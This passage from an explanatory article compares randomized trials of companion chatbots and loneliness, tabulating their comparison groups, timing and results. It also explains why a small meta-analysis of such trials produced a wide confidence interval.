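Li and colleagues' own data support this explanation. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that students felt less negative after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal, though their loneliness was no lower two weeks later. Similarly, Kirk and colleagues found that warm versions of their chatbot left people in a better mood after emotional conversations than cold versions did, by about 2.5 points out of 100, but this advantage faded over the month and did not appear in the final questionnaires.

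Timing can't be the whole explanation, because one longer trial did find a benefit. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes a study of 120 very lonely Chinese students, some of whom were randomly assigned to use Replika. Loneliness fell more in that group than among the other students, and the difference was present at one, three and five months. These students began much lonelier than most people, so they had more room to improve. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of the Sam study, suggests that chatbots might do more for isolated people, such as some older adults, than for students surrounded by possible friends.

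| Trial | Chatbot compared with | When researchers asked | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Other versions of ChatGPT | Over four weeks | No significant difference |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | Word games | Weekly for three weeks | No significant difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | A colder version of the same chatbot | After four weeks | No discernible difference in social health |
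| Li and colleagues | A one-sentence journal; a fellow student | After two weeks | Same as the journal, worse than the student |
| De Freitas and colleagues, in Sasin | Other technology; a person | Around sessions and over a week | Better than the technology, same as the person |
| PsyPost | A control group of very lonely students | After one, three and five months | Better than the control group |

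The disagreement over whether a chatbot matches a person has more to do with who the person was. A stranger in a single session has little time to become more than a stranger. In Li and colleagues' study, students texted the same first-year every day for two weeks, so the stranger could become someone to have lunch with. Li also points to the chance to support someone else, saying that with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back". The students did respond in kind more often to a person than to Sam, though the trial didn't test whether this made them less lonely.

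Each group had only about 100 students, and those who texted each other did so in pairs. If two partners got on well, both probably became less lonely, so their scores are not independent. The benefit of texting a person is therefore less certain than it would be with 100 unconnected students. Sam may also have had a small effect that the trial did not have enough students to detect.

The choice of comparison can change whether a chatbot appears habit-forming. In a follow-up survey four weeks after the Replika trial, 22% of respondents in the chatbot group said they had kept using it, while 62% of those in the word-game group said they had kept playing. Guingrich and Graziano took this as evidence that the chatbot was no more habit-forming than the games. In Li and colleagues' trial, students were more likely to continue with the chatbot than with the journal, and most likely to continue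 texting a person.

### Averaging unlike trials

Researchers usually settle conflicts between small trials with a meta-analysis, which works best when the trials address the same question. A 2026 meta-analysis of trials in older adults pooled three of them and found an average effect of *g* = −0.67. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two groups in standard deviations, corrected for small samples, and a negative value here favours the technology. A benefit of that size would be large, more than twice the average for the psychological treatments mentioned earlier. But the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.57 to 1.23, a range that includes a very large benefit, no effect and serious harm.

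Such an interval could arise if three trials found effects of −1.5, −0.5 and 0. Their average would be −0.67 and their standard deviation 0.76, so the standard error of the average would be 0.76 ÷ √3, or 0.44. With only three results, a common method multiplies the standard error by 4.3 instead of the usual 1.96, because three results give only a rough estimate of how much trials vary. The interval would then run from −2.56 to 1.23, almost exactly the published one. The real trials may have had different results, but an interval that wide usually means that there are few trials and their results disagree, however precise each trial is.

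More trials would narrow the interval without making the average easier to interpret. With ten trials that varied as much around the same average, the interval would run from about −1.21 to −0.12, and a newspaper could report that the technology works. But if some of those trials compared a chatbot with a diary, some with a person and some with nothing, and half of them asked about loneliness straight after a conversation, the average would depend on how many trials of each kind researchers happened to run.
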